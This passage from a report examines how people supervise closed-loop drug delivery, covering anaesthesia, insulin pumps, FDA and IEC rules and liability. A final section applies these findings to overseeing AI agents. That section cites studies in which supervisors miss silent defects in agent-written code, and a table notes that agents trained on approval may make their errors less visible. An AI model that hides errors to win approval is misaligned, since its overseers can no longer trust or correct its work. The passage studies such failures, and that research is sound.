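A closed loop would prevent some of these errors. If someone sets the propofol rate too low, BIS will rise and the loop will give more. But if the cannula has slipped out of the vein, the extra propofol goes into the surrounding tissue and the patient still wakes. As with the leaking Omnipod, the machine records the drug as delivered when it hasn't reached the patient's bloodstream. Chen and colleagues warn that pressure alarms may not detect such a leak, and surgical drapes can hide the arm. The anaesthetist's best clue would be a rising infusion rate with no fall in BIS.

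### What the supervisor noticed, and when

Chen and colleagues also describe a patient who was too lightly anaesthetised because someone had positioned a syringe clip wrongly on the pump. Six minutes after the breathing tube went in, a depth-of-anaesthesia monitor showed the problem, and the patient was in tears. The report is unusually helpful because it gives the signs that revealed the fault and roughly when they appeared.

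MAUDE has fields for the date an event began, who was operating the device, where it happened and the reporter's occupation, but none for when an alarm sounded, when anyone noticed the problem or what they did about it. A reporter can add these details to the written account, but nobody seems to have measured how many do. Ferguson and Lin sorted their 101 reports into 13 themes, such as broken pumps, battery caps and glucose measurement, and none of the themes covers what the user noticed. Only two reports were about alarm errors. They also found few reports of low glucose, possibly because patients do not report it. Someone who treats a low with a glass of juice may not think it worth reporting.

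The missing details affect how much harm a fault does. For the leaking Omnipod pods, the recall record lists "whether and when the user recognizes the device defect" among the things that determine how much insulin a person misses. A leak that might do little harm if someone spotted it within an hour could lead to ketoacidosis if it went unnoticed overnight.

A report would be much more useful for studying supervision if it recorded when the fault began, when the first sign appeared, when the supervisor noticed it and when they acted. A long gap between the fault and the first sign suggests that the device is poor at detecting faults. A long gap between the first sign and the supervisor noticing it suggests that the sign was too weak, the alert never arrived or the supervisor wasn't paying attention. A device log may give the times of an alarm and the user's next action, but only the supervisor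 can report when they first realised that something was wrong.

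## How do designers and regulators provide for a supervisor who may not be watching?

Some safety measures, such as a dose limit or a pump that stops insulin when glucose falls, work even when nobody is paying attention. Warnings, displays and most handovers to manual control help only if a person notices and responds. Trials provide good evidence for automatic insulin suspension, but there is hardly any evidence that measures aimed at the supervisor's attention protect patients.

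The FDA recommends both in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices, which also defines complacency and automation bias. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer can take another approach that satisfies the law. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the matching technical standard, IEC 60601-1-10, as part of *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). A manufacturer can claim compliance with the standard only by meeting its requirements, but the FDA also accepts equivalent methods.

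### Limits on the dose

The FDA suggests that designers limit how much drug the device can give at once and over time, and how fast it can change the rate. The total should include drug that the body has not yet responded to, because a loop that ignores this delay can keep adding drug after the patient has had enough. Devices also need minimum limits. An anaesthesia machine, for example, should never deliver gas with less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air.

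A limit on how fast the infusion rate can change mainly gives the supervisor more time to notice an error. In the earlier worked example, a false BIS reading of 80 made the pump raise the propofol rate from 100 to 160 µg/kg/min. Suppose the designer lets the rate rise by only 5 µg/kg/min each minute. The pump still reaches 160 if nobody checks the patient, but it takes 12 minutes and gives about 360 µg/kg of extra propofol in that time, instead of the 720 it would give without the limit.

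A ceiling would stop the rise, but it is hard to know where to set it. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* describes a closed loop that could raise the estimated propofol concentration to 15 micrograms per millilitre. That is five times the ceiling in the Brussels trial, which anaesthetists sometimes had to lift. A ceiling of 15 would rarely interfere with treatment, but would allow a very large overdose in a patient who needs only sedation.

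*Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification* (2018) describes a safety system that keeps the infusion within propofol's therapeutic window, the range between too little drug and too much. Only patients with extreme responses should reach the edge of that range. When one does, the clinician learns that the patient is unusual and can decide what to do while the system holds the limit. However, clinicians cannot routinely measure propofol in the blood during surgery, so the system predicts the concentration from a model of the average patient. Those predictions are probably least reliable for the unusual patients who reach the limit.

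Dose limits matter most when the supervisor cannot act. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (2025) describes the RNS System, an implanted brain stimulator for epilepsy, which gives at most five stimulations in a row for each event it detects. Patients can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet near the implant, unless that option is disabled, but they may be unable to do so during a seizure.

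### Showing how hard the controller is working

Good control can hide a patient's deterioration, so the dose may be the only sign of trouble. The 2020 amendment to the IEC standard requires a device to display and log the current target, measurement and dose, as well as any other patient measurement the algorithm uses.

These requirements leave two gaps. An anaesthetist who sees only the current rate of 140 µg/kg/min does not know it was 100 half an hour ago, so the FDA recommends showing past doses too, with alarms where necessary. The IEC also lets manufacturers display and log either the dose the algorithm ordered or the dose the pump delivered. If a pump leaks, a display of the ordered dose will look normal.

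The FDA also recommends a warning when the device approaches its limits, for example when it has delivered the maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. This can indicate blocked tubing or a cannula that has slipped out of a vein. Deciding how long to wait before warning is difficult, and the 670G and 780G insulin pumps set different limits. A shorter wait detects a blocked tube sooner but interrupts more users whose tubing is fine.

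The FDA's list of what to log goes further than the IEC's and includes every change of mode, every input to the user interface and the number of times a clinician intervened. A log can't help the patient at the time, but if manufacturers followed the FDA's advice and shared their logs, researchers could count overrides, which few trials of closed-loop anaesthesia have done.

### What happens when a sensor comes off

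The FDA recommends that a device start automatic control only when it has enough information about the patient, and that it give the user the information they need when automatic control ends. In the FDA's example, a drug delivery device whose sensor disconnects alerts the user and switches to a predetermined dose, without feedback from the patient.

Suppose an anaesthetist is supervising a propofol loop. The surgeon has reached a painful part of the operation, so over half an hour the loop has raised the infusion rate from 100 to 140 µg/kg/min to keep BIS at 50. Then the electrodes come off the patient's forehead.

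The device has to detect when it has lost the signal. A complete disconnection is easy to detect, but a loose electrode may keep producing numbers. The intensive care loop stopped automatic control when the monitor's signal-quality score fell below 50%. Wahlquist and colleagues note that low scores are common in surgery because of forehead movement, poor sensor placement or interference from electric scalpels. A false reading with a good quality score would not trigger the fallback.

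Next, the device needs a dose to fall back to. It could switch to a preset rate, but if that rate is 100 µg/kg/min, this patient gets 40 less than they need. In the earlier example, each 20 µg/kg/min changed BIS by 10 points, so BIS would drift up to 70 and the patient might wake. The intensive care loop instead held propofol at its most recent concentration. That would suit this patient for now, but when the painful part ends, the same dose would take BIS down to 30. If electrical noise had driven the dose up just before the signal failed, the device would hold that mistaken dose. Neither choice is safe for long, and with the electrodes off, there is no BIS reading to show the change.

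The anaesthetist must also notice the alarm, which may sound like the loose-sensor alarms that staff hear all day. They then need to know what the patient has been getting. The FDA wants the display to show how much drug the device gave in automatic mode, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. The anaesthetist can then see that the patient recently needed a rate of 140 and raise the rate before reattaching the electrodes. If the screen shows only a sensor fault, they may deal with the electrodes first and leave the patient on too little propofol.

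Until the BIS signal returns, the anaesthetist has to judge depth of anaesthesia from signs such as blood pressure and heart rate. Movement doesn't help if the patient has had a muscle relaxant.

Returning to automatic control can also cause problems. The FDA recommends that the device ask the user about any doses given by hand, so that its limits on the total dose remain correct. The intensive care loop resumed by itself as soon as the signal was good again. That saves work, but a nurse who doesn't realise the loop has restarted might give an extra dose just as it raises the rate.

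A handover can fail too often even when each step is fairly reliable. The device must detect the fault, and the anaesthetist must notice the alarm, understand it and act correctly. If each of these four steps has an independent 95% chance of success, the handover succeeds only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time.

The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time when they design a fallback that needs a response. A person asleep with an insulin pump could take several hours to respond. In *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, a trial protocol, the pump returns to its preprogrammed insulin delivery within 30 minutes of losing the glucose signal, without anyone having to wake up.

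Designers can also try to avoid the handover. Wahlquist and colleagues propose software that estimates the depth of anaesthesia while the signal is poor, so the loop can keep running. This could bridge a short gap, but without a working sensor the software cannot detect that the surgeon has just made an incision. *Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a design in which central software sends each bedside device several commands in advance. If the next message doesn't arrive, the device moves to the next command on its list, and when it reaches the last one it switches to a fail-safe mode.

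### Testing and training the supervisor

When a manufacturer's instructions rely on the user to recognise an emergency and step in, FDA guidance recommends that the manufacturer provide test results to justify this reliance. This is probably the guidance's most valuable recommendation on supervision, because it treats the supervisor as a safety component that needs testing like any other.

However, the FDA sets no pass mark. In a usability test with 15 participants, like Ansermino and colleagues', the true failure rate could be as high as 18% even if everyone responded correctly. The agency required a far more demanding alarm study for Sedasys.

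Most such testing takes place in simulators, where participants know that something is likely to happen. The FDA acknowledges that manufacturers cannot always predict automation-related mistakes until people use the device in realistic conditions. It recommends designing tests to detect complacency and automation bias, and recording how users respond to faults during clinical studies. But it gives no specific advice on how to run those studies, because the devices vary so much. Lenz (2022) had already noted in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that clinical testing was not a major focus of the draft.

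The FDA suggests that trainees may need to experience complacency, automation bias and loss of situational awareness for themselves, along with failures of the automation and its warnings. For example, a trainer could let a simulated operation run smoothly for an hour, then feed the loop a false BIS reading without an alarm and show the trainee how long they took to notice.

Practice that includes machine failures could plausibly work, but the FDA cites no trial showing that it does. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice with failures may do better because it gives people a reason to doubt the machine, but that doubt could fade after hundreds of uneventful operations. A useful trial would randomly assign anaesthetists to training with or without failures, then stage a fault several months later.

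### What manufacturers wanted, and what has changed since

Companies that commented on the 2021 draft mostly asked for more guidance. *Device companies urge FDA to refine guidance on PCLC devices* (Eglovitch, 2022) reports that BD wanted the scope to include systems that control body temperature. GE Healthcare asked for a format and examples for the analysis of how people might misuse a device. It also wanted sensor drift added to the list of risks, and Medtronic wanted sensor failure added. None of the comments described in the article disputed the advice about complacency or training.

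Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that the FDA added temperature systems, sensor drift and sensor faults to the guidance but did not supply the format GE wanted. Medtronic had suggested that a device with a failed sensor could switch to a backup sensor or to "state estimation", which is roughly what Wahlquist and colleagues propose. The FDA kept the backup sensor but replaced state estimation with fallback modes.

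The guidance has little on machine learning. The FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model, how they trained it and whether the data represent the intended patients, but otherwise tells them to discuss their plans with the agency. The IEC standard covers neural networks along with other controllers. The FDA also recommends that the instructions explain how the device works in enough detail for users to recognise when it is reaching its limits, which may be especially difficult when the manufacturer's own engineers only partly understand the algorithm.

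The main recommendations have not changed since 2023. The FDA has added a note about its new quality rule for manufacturers, which took effect on 2 February 2026. It considers the rule substantially similar to the old one. It also revised its cybersecurity guidance to match the rule (DLA Piper, *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance*, 2026). In January 2026 the agency updated its guidance on clinical decision support (ArentFox Schiff, *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*), but that guidance covers software that advises clinicians and leaves the action to them. A second edition of the IEC standard is being prepared, and a committee draft is scheduled for May 2026.

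### Which measures work when nobody is watching?

| Measure | Effect if nobody is watching | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Dose and rate limits | Cap or slow an overdose | A limit set too high, or a person who lifts it |
| Automatic insulin suspension | Stops further insulin | A sensor that reads too high, or that the user has taken off |
| Fallback to a fixed dose | Protects the patient for a while | A change in what the patient needs |
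| Alarms, warnings and dose displays | None | A supervisor who doesn't notice, or doesn't understand |
| Failure training | None | Time, and long periods without faults |
| Logs | None for this patient | Nobody reads them |

The evidence for dose limits comes mostly from engineering. A designer can show that a pump will not exceed its limit, but the closed-loop anaesthesia trials did not compare the same system with and without a limit, so they don't show how many patients a limit protects.

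Automatic insulin suspension has better evidence. ASPIRE In-Home, a 2013 trial, randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes and low glucose at night to a pump with or without automatic suspension. All of them wore glucose sensors. Over three months, a measure combining the depth and duration of night-time lows was 37.5% lower with suspension, and HbA1c did not get worse. Four people had severe hypoglycaemia, all in the group without suspension, but that is too few to show much. The trial measured lows with the same type of sensor that triggered the suspension, so its main result would not include lows that the sensor missed.

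Sensor errors are a serious weakness. In the home trial protocol, the closed loop stops insulin when the sensor reads 77 mg/dL or less, or when glucose is falling fast. Participants recalibrate the sensor if it reads more than 54 mg/dL above a finger-prick test. A sensor that read 54 mg/dL too high would pass this check, and if the error stayed constant as glucose fell, the person's true glucose would be 23 mg/dL when the reading reached 77. The rule about falling glucose helps because a constant error does not change how fast the reading falls. However, *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a 2011 review, notes that the sensors of the time were prone to errors when glucose was low or changing quickly, the same conditions in which the system needs to stop insulin.

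Automatic protection can also make people less careful. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* mentions concerns that closed-loop devices give caregivers a false sense of security. If they do, supervisors could watch less closely and so undo some of the benefit of a dose limit.

Even automatic suspension works only if a person leaves it on. The woman described by Choudhary and Amiel began turning it off at night because of the alarms.

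## Who answers for harm when a supervised machine gives the drug?

When the safeguards on a closed loop fail and a patient is hurt, the clinician, the hospital and the manufacturer may all be liable. In the United States, federal law often protects the manufacturer if its device went through the FDA's full approval process. In the EU, from 9 December 2026, the manufacturer of a defective new product will have to compensate the patient in full, even if a clinician's slow response added to the harm. Courts have said little about automated dosing itself, because the best-documented lawsuits over insulin pumps mostly concern other faults.

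### One overdose and three possible defendants

Suppose a closed loop is giving propofol at 100 µg/kg/min when electrical noise makes the BIS monitor read 80. As in the earlier example, the pump raises the rate to 160. Five minutes later an alarm warns that the rate has been unusually high. A prompt anaesthetist would stop the extra drug within a minute, but this one takes seven. The patient's blood pressure drops, and the patient suffers a brain injury.

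extra drug before the alarm = 5 × 60 = 300 µg/kg

extra drug during a prompt response = 1 × 60 = 60 µg/kg

extra drug because of the delay = 6 × 60 = 360 µg/kg

To win a negligence claim against the anaesthetist, the patient generally has to prove that a reasonably competent colleague would have responded sooner and that the delay caused the injury. The delay accounts for half of the extra drug, but it did not necessarily cause half of the injury. If the first 360 µg/kg would have caused the same injury on its own, a prompt response would not have prevented it.

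A seven-minute delay in responding might be reasonable if the anaesthetist was dealing with a blocked airway, but not if they were reading their phone. Alarm fatigue may explain a slow response without excusing it, because the test is what a competent anaesthetist should have done. Hindsight may also affect expert witnesses, who know how the case ended, as did the reviewers who blamed lapses of awareness for most of the malpractice claims described earlier.

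A hospital usually answers for the negligence of its employees. In England, the NHS trust normally pays the compensation rather than the anaesthetist. Many American anaesthetists work for separate groups, which can make it harder to hold the hospital responsible for their mistakes. A hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it never trained the anaesthetist to use the loop, ignored a recall, or gave one person two operating theatres to watch. Any of these failures might explain the seven minutes better than the anaesthetist's carelessness.

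The patient could sue the manufacturer, alleging a fault in that particular unit, a bad design or an inadequate warning. The design claim might be that the pump should have limited how fast the rate could rise. In the earlier example, such a limit halved the extra drug given over 12 minutes. The warning claim is harder because many US states apply the "learned intermediary" doctrine. KFF Health News' *Deep Flaws in FDA Oversight of Medical Devices, and Patient Harm, Exposed* explains that this doctrine requires a manufacturer to warn only the physician. Both sides would want the device's log, which should record when the alarm sounded and when the anaesthetist acted.

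### When US law protects the manufacturer

A US patient harmed by a medical device may be unable to sue over its design. A 1976 federal law prevents states from setting safety requirements for a device that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a doctor had inflated a balloon catheter beyond its rated pressure, and it burst in the patient's artery. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 that the patient could not sue the manufacturer under state law for negligence or defective design, because the FDA had approved the design and a jury verdict against it would in effect be a state requirement for a different one.

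Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, argued that a jury sees the patient a device harmed but not the patients it helped, while the FDA weighs both. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, did not believe Congress had meant to take away injured people's right to compensation. Her objection is strongest for dangers the FDA did not know about when it approved the device, because it could not have weighed them.

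The protection depends on how the device reached the market. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Rieger v. Medtronic MiniMed, Inc* (2025) sets out the two main routes. Premarket approval is a review of safety and effectiveness, which took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours per device according to figures the Supreme Court cited in 1996. The other route, 510(k), took about 20 hours and mainly checks that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court has held that a 510(k) review does not block state claims, so patients have more freedom to sue over devices that the FDA examined less closely.

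A patient can still sue over a device with premarket approval if the manufacturer broke a federal requirement and state law imposes the same duty. For example, a claim could go ahead if the FDA had approved a propofol loop with a rate limit and a factory error left the limit out of one unit. But only the federal government can enforce the FDA's rules themselves, so the patient's claim also needs a traditional ground in state law. In a 2026 insulin pump case, Medtronic argued that the plaintiff had failed to "thread the narrow gap" between these two restrictions, according to *Medtronic Says Insulin Pump Claims Preempted, Seeks Dismissal With Prejudice* (Mealey's, 2026).

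*Riegel* protects manufacturers but not clinicians or hospitals. If the propofol loop had premarket approval and matched its approved design, the slow anaesthetist and the hospital could be the only defendants left.

### Which closed-loop devices does *Riegel* cover?

Sedasys, End-tidal Control and the 670G insulin system all had premarket approval, so *Riegel* covers them. Newer insulin systems mostly go through 510(k), a shorter route. The FDA cleared the MiniMed 780G pump this way in July 2025 and SmartGuard, its maker's automatic dosing technology, in August. The 780G had previously held premarket approval, so a person's right to sue could depend on which version they wore.

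Manufacturers of these newer systems may still have a defence. When the FDA creates a category for a new kind of moderate-risk device, it can set "special controls" that every device in the category must meet. Tauber (2024), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, describes a ruling that the controls for one category of glucose sensor were specific enough to bar state claims. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *A De Novo Look at the FDA's De Novo Classification Process* describes another court's ruling that the controls for a different device were too generic to do so. The dosing algorithm has its own category and special controls, which a court could find either specific enough or too generic.

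*Riegel* looks secure. Reed Smith's *DiToto Is a Total Mess* reports that the Supreme Court treated it as "dispositive" in a 2026 case, *Monsanto v. Durnell*. But the *Riegel* defence does not always succeed. The same article, also written from the defence side, criticises a Maryland judge's May ruling against the manufacturer of a device with premarket approval.

### The EU's new liability rules

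The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules that date from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A pump first supplied on or before that date generally stays under the old rules, even if it injures someone in 2030.

Under both sets of rules, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The new directive makes clear that software counts as a product, and manufacturers stay responsible for defects that their own later updates introduce.

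Several provisions would help the patient in the propofol case. Manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable misuse, and the directive's explanatory recitals include a machine user's "lack of concentration" as an example. An anaesthetist whose attention drifts two hours into an uneventful operation seems to fit this example. A warning in the manual alone does not make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, as with an alarm, a court must also consider whether it failed to do so.

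The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if the device lacks logging that the law requires. When a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely. The recitals mention that innovative medical devices and machine learning might make a case this difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

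The late response can reduce the patient's compensation only if the patient was the supervisor. Suppose the loop was defective, the patient's losses are €100,000, and a court considers the supervisor 30% to blame. If the supervisor is an anaesthetist, the manufacturer still owes the patient the full €100,000, although national law may let it recover some of that from the anaesthetist or the hospital. If the supervisor is the patient, as with an insulin pump, the court may reduce the award to €70,000 or refuse it altogether.

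The directive does not replace national negligence law, so the patient could still sue the anaesthetist or the hospital. But an EU patient with a strong case against the manufacturer has less need to blame the anaesthetist than an American whose claim *Riegel* blocks.

### Article 14 and the duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act sets oversight duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supervisor should be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system and stop it. Under Article 26, a hospital or other organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

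These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules. The European Parliament gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into products covered by EU safety laws, which Freshfields says include medical devices. The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit scoring.

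The rules could change again before they apply. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending proposal to make the EU's medical device rules the main framework for AI in medical devices. If it passes, Article 14 may apply to closed-loop systems in a different form or only indirectly.

Many closed loops may also fall outside the AI Act. The Act defines AI partly by its ability to infer how to produce an output, and its recitals exclude software that only follows rules people have written. The proportional controller in the earlier example follows a fixed formula, so it would probably not count as AI, while a controller that learned its dosing from patient data probably would. Both controllers still need a supervisor who notices when the BIS reading is false.

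Article 14's requirements for displays and stop controls are more useful than its treatment of automation bias, because knowing about a bias does not remove it and the article sets no minimum rate at which supervisors must catch faults. The article's biggest effect could come through the liability directive, under which a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A manufacturer that made its loop very hard to override might then have to prove that the loop was not defective.

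### Does the blame fall on the nearest human?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people blame the human nearest to an automated system even when that person had little control over it. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because in Elish's account the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

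One of Elish's main examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots responded wrongly and lost control. American news reports focused more on the pilots than on the fact that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The controls also did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

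The propofol case is similar. A sensor fails, the machine behaves as designed, and a person has a few minutes to work out what is happening. But Elish is writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and does not claim that every automated system produces a crumple zone. When software errors in the Therac-25 radiation machine caused massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer, partly because the investigation was well advanced by the time the accidents became public. The operators also had no way to see the fault.

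Lawsuits over insulin pumps provide a rough test. The table shows five of them, all against Medtronic companies.

| Case | Alleged harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, filed 2020 | Overdose and seizures | Confidential settlement |
| Kubicki, 2018 ruling | Severe low glucose and brain injury | Most pump claims barred, but one went ahead with several about the tubing |
| Wiggins, 2024 ruling | Fatal overdose | Judgment for the company before trial |
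| Rieger, 2025 ruling | Low glucose and a fall from a staircase | All claims barred |
| Washington State, 2026 | Fatal ketoacidosis | Company asked the court to dismiss the case in August |

Nobody in these cases seems to have put the main blame on a clinician. The families blamed the manufacturer, which denied responsibility. This doesn't refute Elish, because people who sue a manufacturer have already decided that the device was at fault. Cases against clinicians would be filed as malpractice, and settlements are often confidential. KFF Health News reported that Medtronic disclosed in an August 2023 securities filing that it faced more than 60 lawsuits from injured patients and their families. It also reported that some pump cases had ended in confidential settlements, while others were pending or had been dismissed.

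The rulings show how hard it is to make a manufacturer pay for an injury. Jack Rieger's lawyers argued that the part of his pump that delivered insulin came from an older model that had only a 510(k) review. The Los Angeles court ruled that the FDA's later approval covered the whole pump. In *Kubicki v. Medtronic, Inc* (2018), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia allowed several claims about the tubing and a claim that a manufacturing fault had made the pump defective. The company argued that the patient, a 19-year-old student, had not been wearing the pump when her glucose fell.

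However, these cases are a poor test of automation. Rieger's and Kubicki's pumps could display sensor readings but did not use them to set the dose. The Wiggins case was about a ring that held the insulin reservoir in place. A case like the propofol example, in which an algorithm gives the wrong dose and a clinician responds late, is hard to find in the public record. Fear of such a case may still affect what hospitals buy, as one anaesthesia manager suspected it had with Sedasys.

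There is also a good argument for naming a responsible clinician. Someone has to decide whether the loop suits the patient, and a person who will answer for the result has a reason to check the electrodes and to refuse to watch two theatres at once. Japan's regulator required an anaesthetist to supervise AsisTIVA, and the FDA required someone with no other task to watch each Sedasys patient. No trial of closed-loop drug delivery seems to have tested whether naming a responsible person makes patients safer, but it probably does if that person has the time, information and authority to act.

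Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine cannot be accountable in the same way. The disagreement is mostly about whether responsibility matches control. The anaesthetist in the propofol case could have stopped the pump as soon as the alarm sounded, so it is fair to question their conduct over the next seven minutes. Blaming them for the first five minutes is harder to justify, unless they had reason to doubt the BIS reading.

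### When the patient is the supervisor

People with insulin pumps take on many of a clinician's duties, but they have no hospital to share the responsibility. Their training covers how to run the loop each day and when to leave automatic mode, and safety notices can give them more to check.

Carlton Gautney, a 59-year-old police dispatcher, wore a MiniMed insulin pump. In March 2020 Medtronic sent him a form letter asking him to make sure that the pump's retainer ring locked in place. According to KFF Health News, he replied, "It's fine right now". He died less than two months later. His daughter, Carla Wiggins, believes that the ring was cracked and that he may not have recognised the problem. She argued that patients should never have to work out whether their pump is faulty.

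Medtronic denied that the pump had failed or caused the death. Its lawyers at Greenberg Traurig (2024) report that a federal judge ended the case in the company's favour after a long hearing on expert evidence. The ruling does not settle whether the letter asked too much of him. But by November 2019 the company had logged more than 74,000 complaints about the rings. It knew far more about the problem than any one user could, which is a good reason not to rely mainly on users to find it.

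A user's mistakes can still reduce their compensation. Most US states lower an award if the injured person was partly at fault, and the EU directive allows the same. In the EU, manufacturers may also escape liability for harm caused by a missing safety update if they supplied the update and the owner did not install it. A user who ignores an update to their pump's app could therefore weaken a later claim.

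Children are in a better legal position than adults. If a defective pump injures a child after a parent sleeps through its alarm, the parent is a third party, so on the directive's wording the manufacturer would still owe the child full compensation. An injured adult who slept through the same alarm might receive less.

The AI Act's duties for organisations that use AI do not apply to personal, non-professional use, so a patient who wears an insulin pump at home, unlike a hospital, would not have to meet Article 26's requirements for competence and training. The manufacturer would still have to design the system for the people who will supervise it, including when they are tired or asleep.

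### Who is responsible for a system the user built?

People who build their own closed loop from open-source software have the weakest claim if the algorithm gives a wrong dose. The EU directive excludes free and open-source software that volunteers develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so a user who is given too much insulin can't use it to claim against the volunteers who wrote the code. National negligence law might still apply, but the user would have to prove that a particular person was careless, and it was the user who chose and set up the system.

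The pump and sensor are still commercial products, and their manufacturers remain liable for defects in them. If the software orders 1 unit and the pump delivers 3, the user could have a claim against the pump's manufacturer. If the software wrongly orders 3 units and the pump delivers them, the pump has worked correctly. The user might argue that the manufacturer should have foreseen the connection, since courts must consider how other products could affect a device. But under the recitals, merely making the connection technically possible does not make a manufacturer responsible for outside software.

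If a company builds the volunteers' open-source software into a commercial insulin system and the code is defective, the company is liable and the volunteers are not. Users of a commercial system based on Loop could therefore claim against the manufacturer, while people who install Loop themselves may have nobody to claim against, even if the same defect harms both groups.

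## Which findings carry over to supervising general autonomous AI?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, such as running code, placing orders or sending messages. The findings on attention seem to carry over well to people who supervise agents. In studies from 2026, supervisors approved nearly every request for permission, missed errors that raised no alarm, and felt confident while missing them. The findings on dose limits, fallback modes and handovers carry over only where someone can define what counts as too much and undo what the agent has done. Most of the measurements come from software development, which is probably the easiest agent work to supervise because people can test code before they release it.

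### How an agent differs from a drug loop

| Condition | Drug loop | AI agent | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One number, such as a BIS of 50 | A request in words, which the agent may misread | Harder, because no single reading shows an error |
| Limits | A known range of safe doses | Seldom an agreed range for a plan or a piece of research | Harder, because designers cannot cap every kind of mistake |
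| Pace | A few drugs that act over minutes | Many actions, often in parallel and sometimes complete within seconds | Harder while the agent is running |
| Checking | Vital signs or a finger-prick test | Tests for code, but often only expert judgement for research or business | Depends on the task |
| Fallback | Manual control or a fixed dose | A pause, or an earlier copy of the work | Easier if people can reverse the agent's actions, harder if not |
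| Skill | The supervisor can usually do the task | The agent may be better at it than the supervisor | Harder, because correct work may look wrong |
| Response to the supervisor | The algorithm has no model of the supervisor | Training may reward whatever supervisors approve | Harder, because errors may become less visible |

General AI agents are in some ways easier to supervise than these medical systems. A programmer can leave an agent's code unreleased overnight and have a colleague read it, whereas an anaesthetist cannot pause the patient. An agent can also stop to ask what its user wants. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

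Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the older findings transfer because they concern people. They apply to AI agents Bainbridge's argument that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions while its plan is still unfolding. Some of their evidence is weak, such as developers' own accounts of losing concentration and a study of brain activity during essay writing. But earlier experiments on automation also support the argument, since they found complacency in experts as well as novices.

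The opposing view is that the tasks differ too much for the findings to carry over. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research on supervision studied trained operators of fixed-function machines, whereas ordinary people now give agents open-ended tasks in everyday language. An anaesthetist is therefore a poor model for someone whose agent is sorting their email. A person with an insulin pump is a better one, because they supervise it for years, usually while doing something else, and with much less training. Even so, the pump adjusts only one drug, and a blood test can show whether it is working.

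Both views can be right. How closely people watch depends largely on how often the machine is right and what else they have to do, and agents resemble drug loops in both respects. Whether close watching is enough to catch an error depends on the task.

### Vigilance

Complacency tends to develop when a machine is usually right and its supervisor has other work. Both conditions often hold for AI agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), eight of the 12 people who used an agent that operates a web browser wanted to do something else while it ran.

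*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on missed errors. Each of the 36 participants used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and in the other two contained a defect that the checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

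They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most participants checked the code, but many of their checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance should return to zero. The table traces all 71 cases.

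| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest losses were among people who checked only in a general way, such as by asking the agent to review its own code. This resembles automation bias more than complacency, so checking the same information more often would not help.

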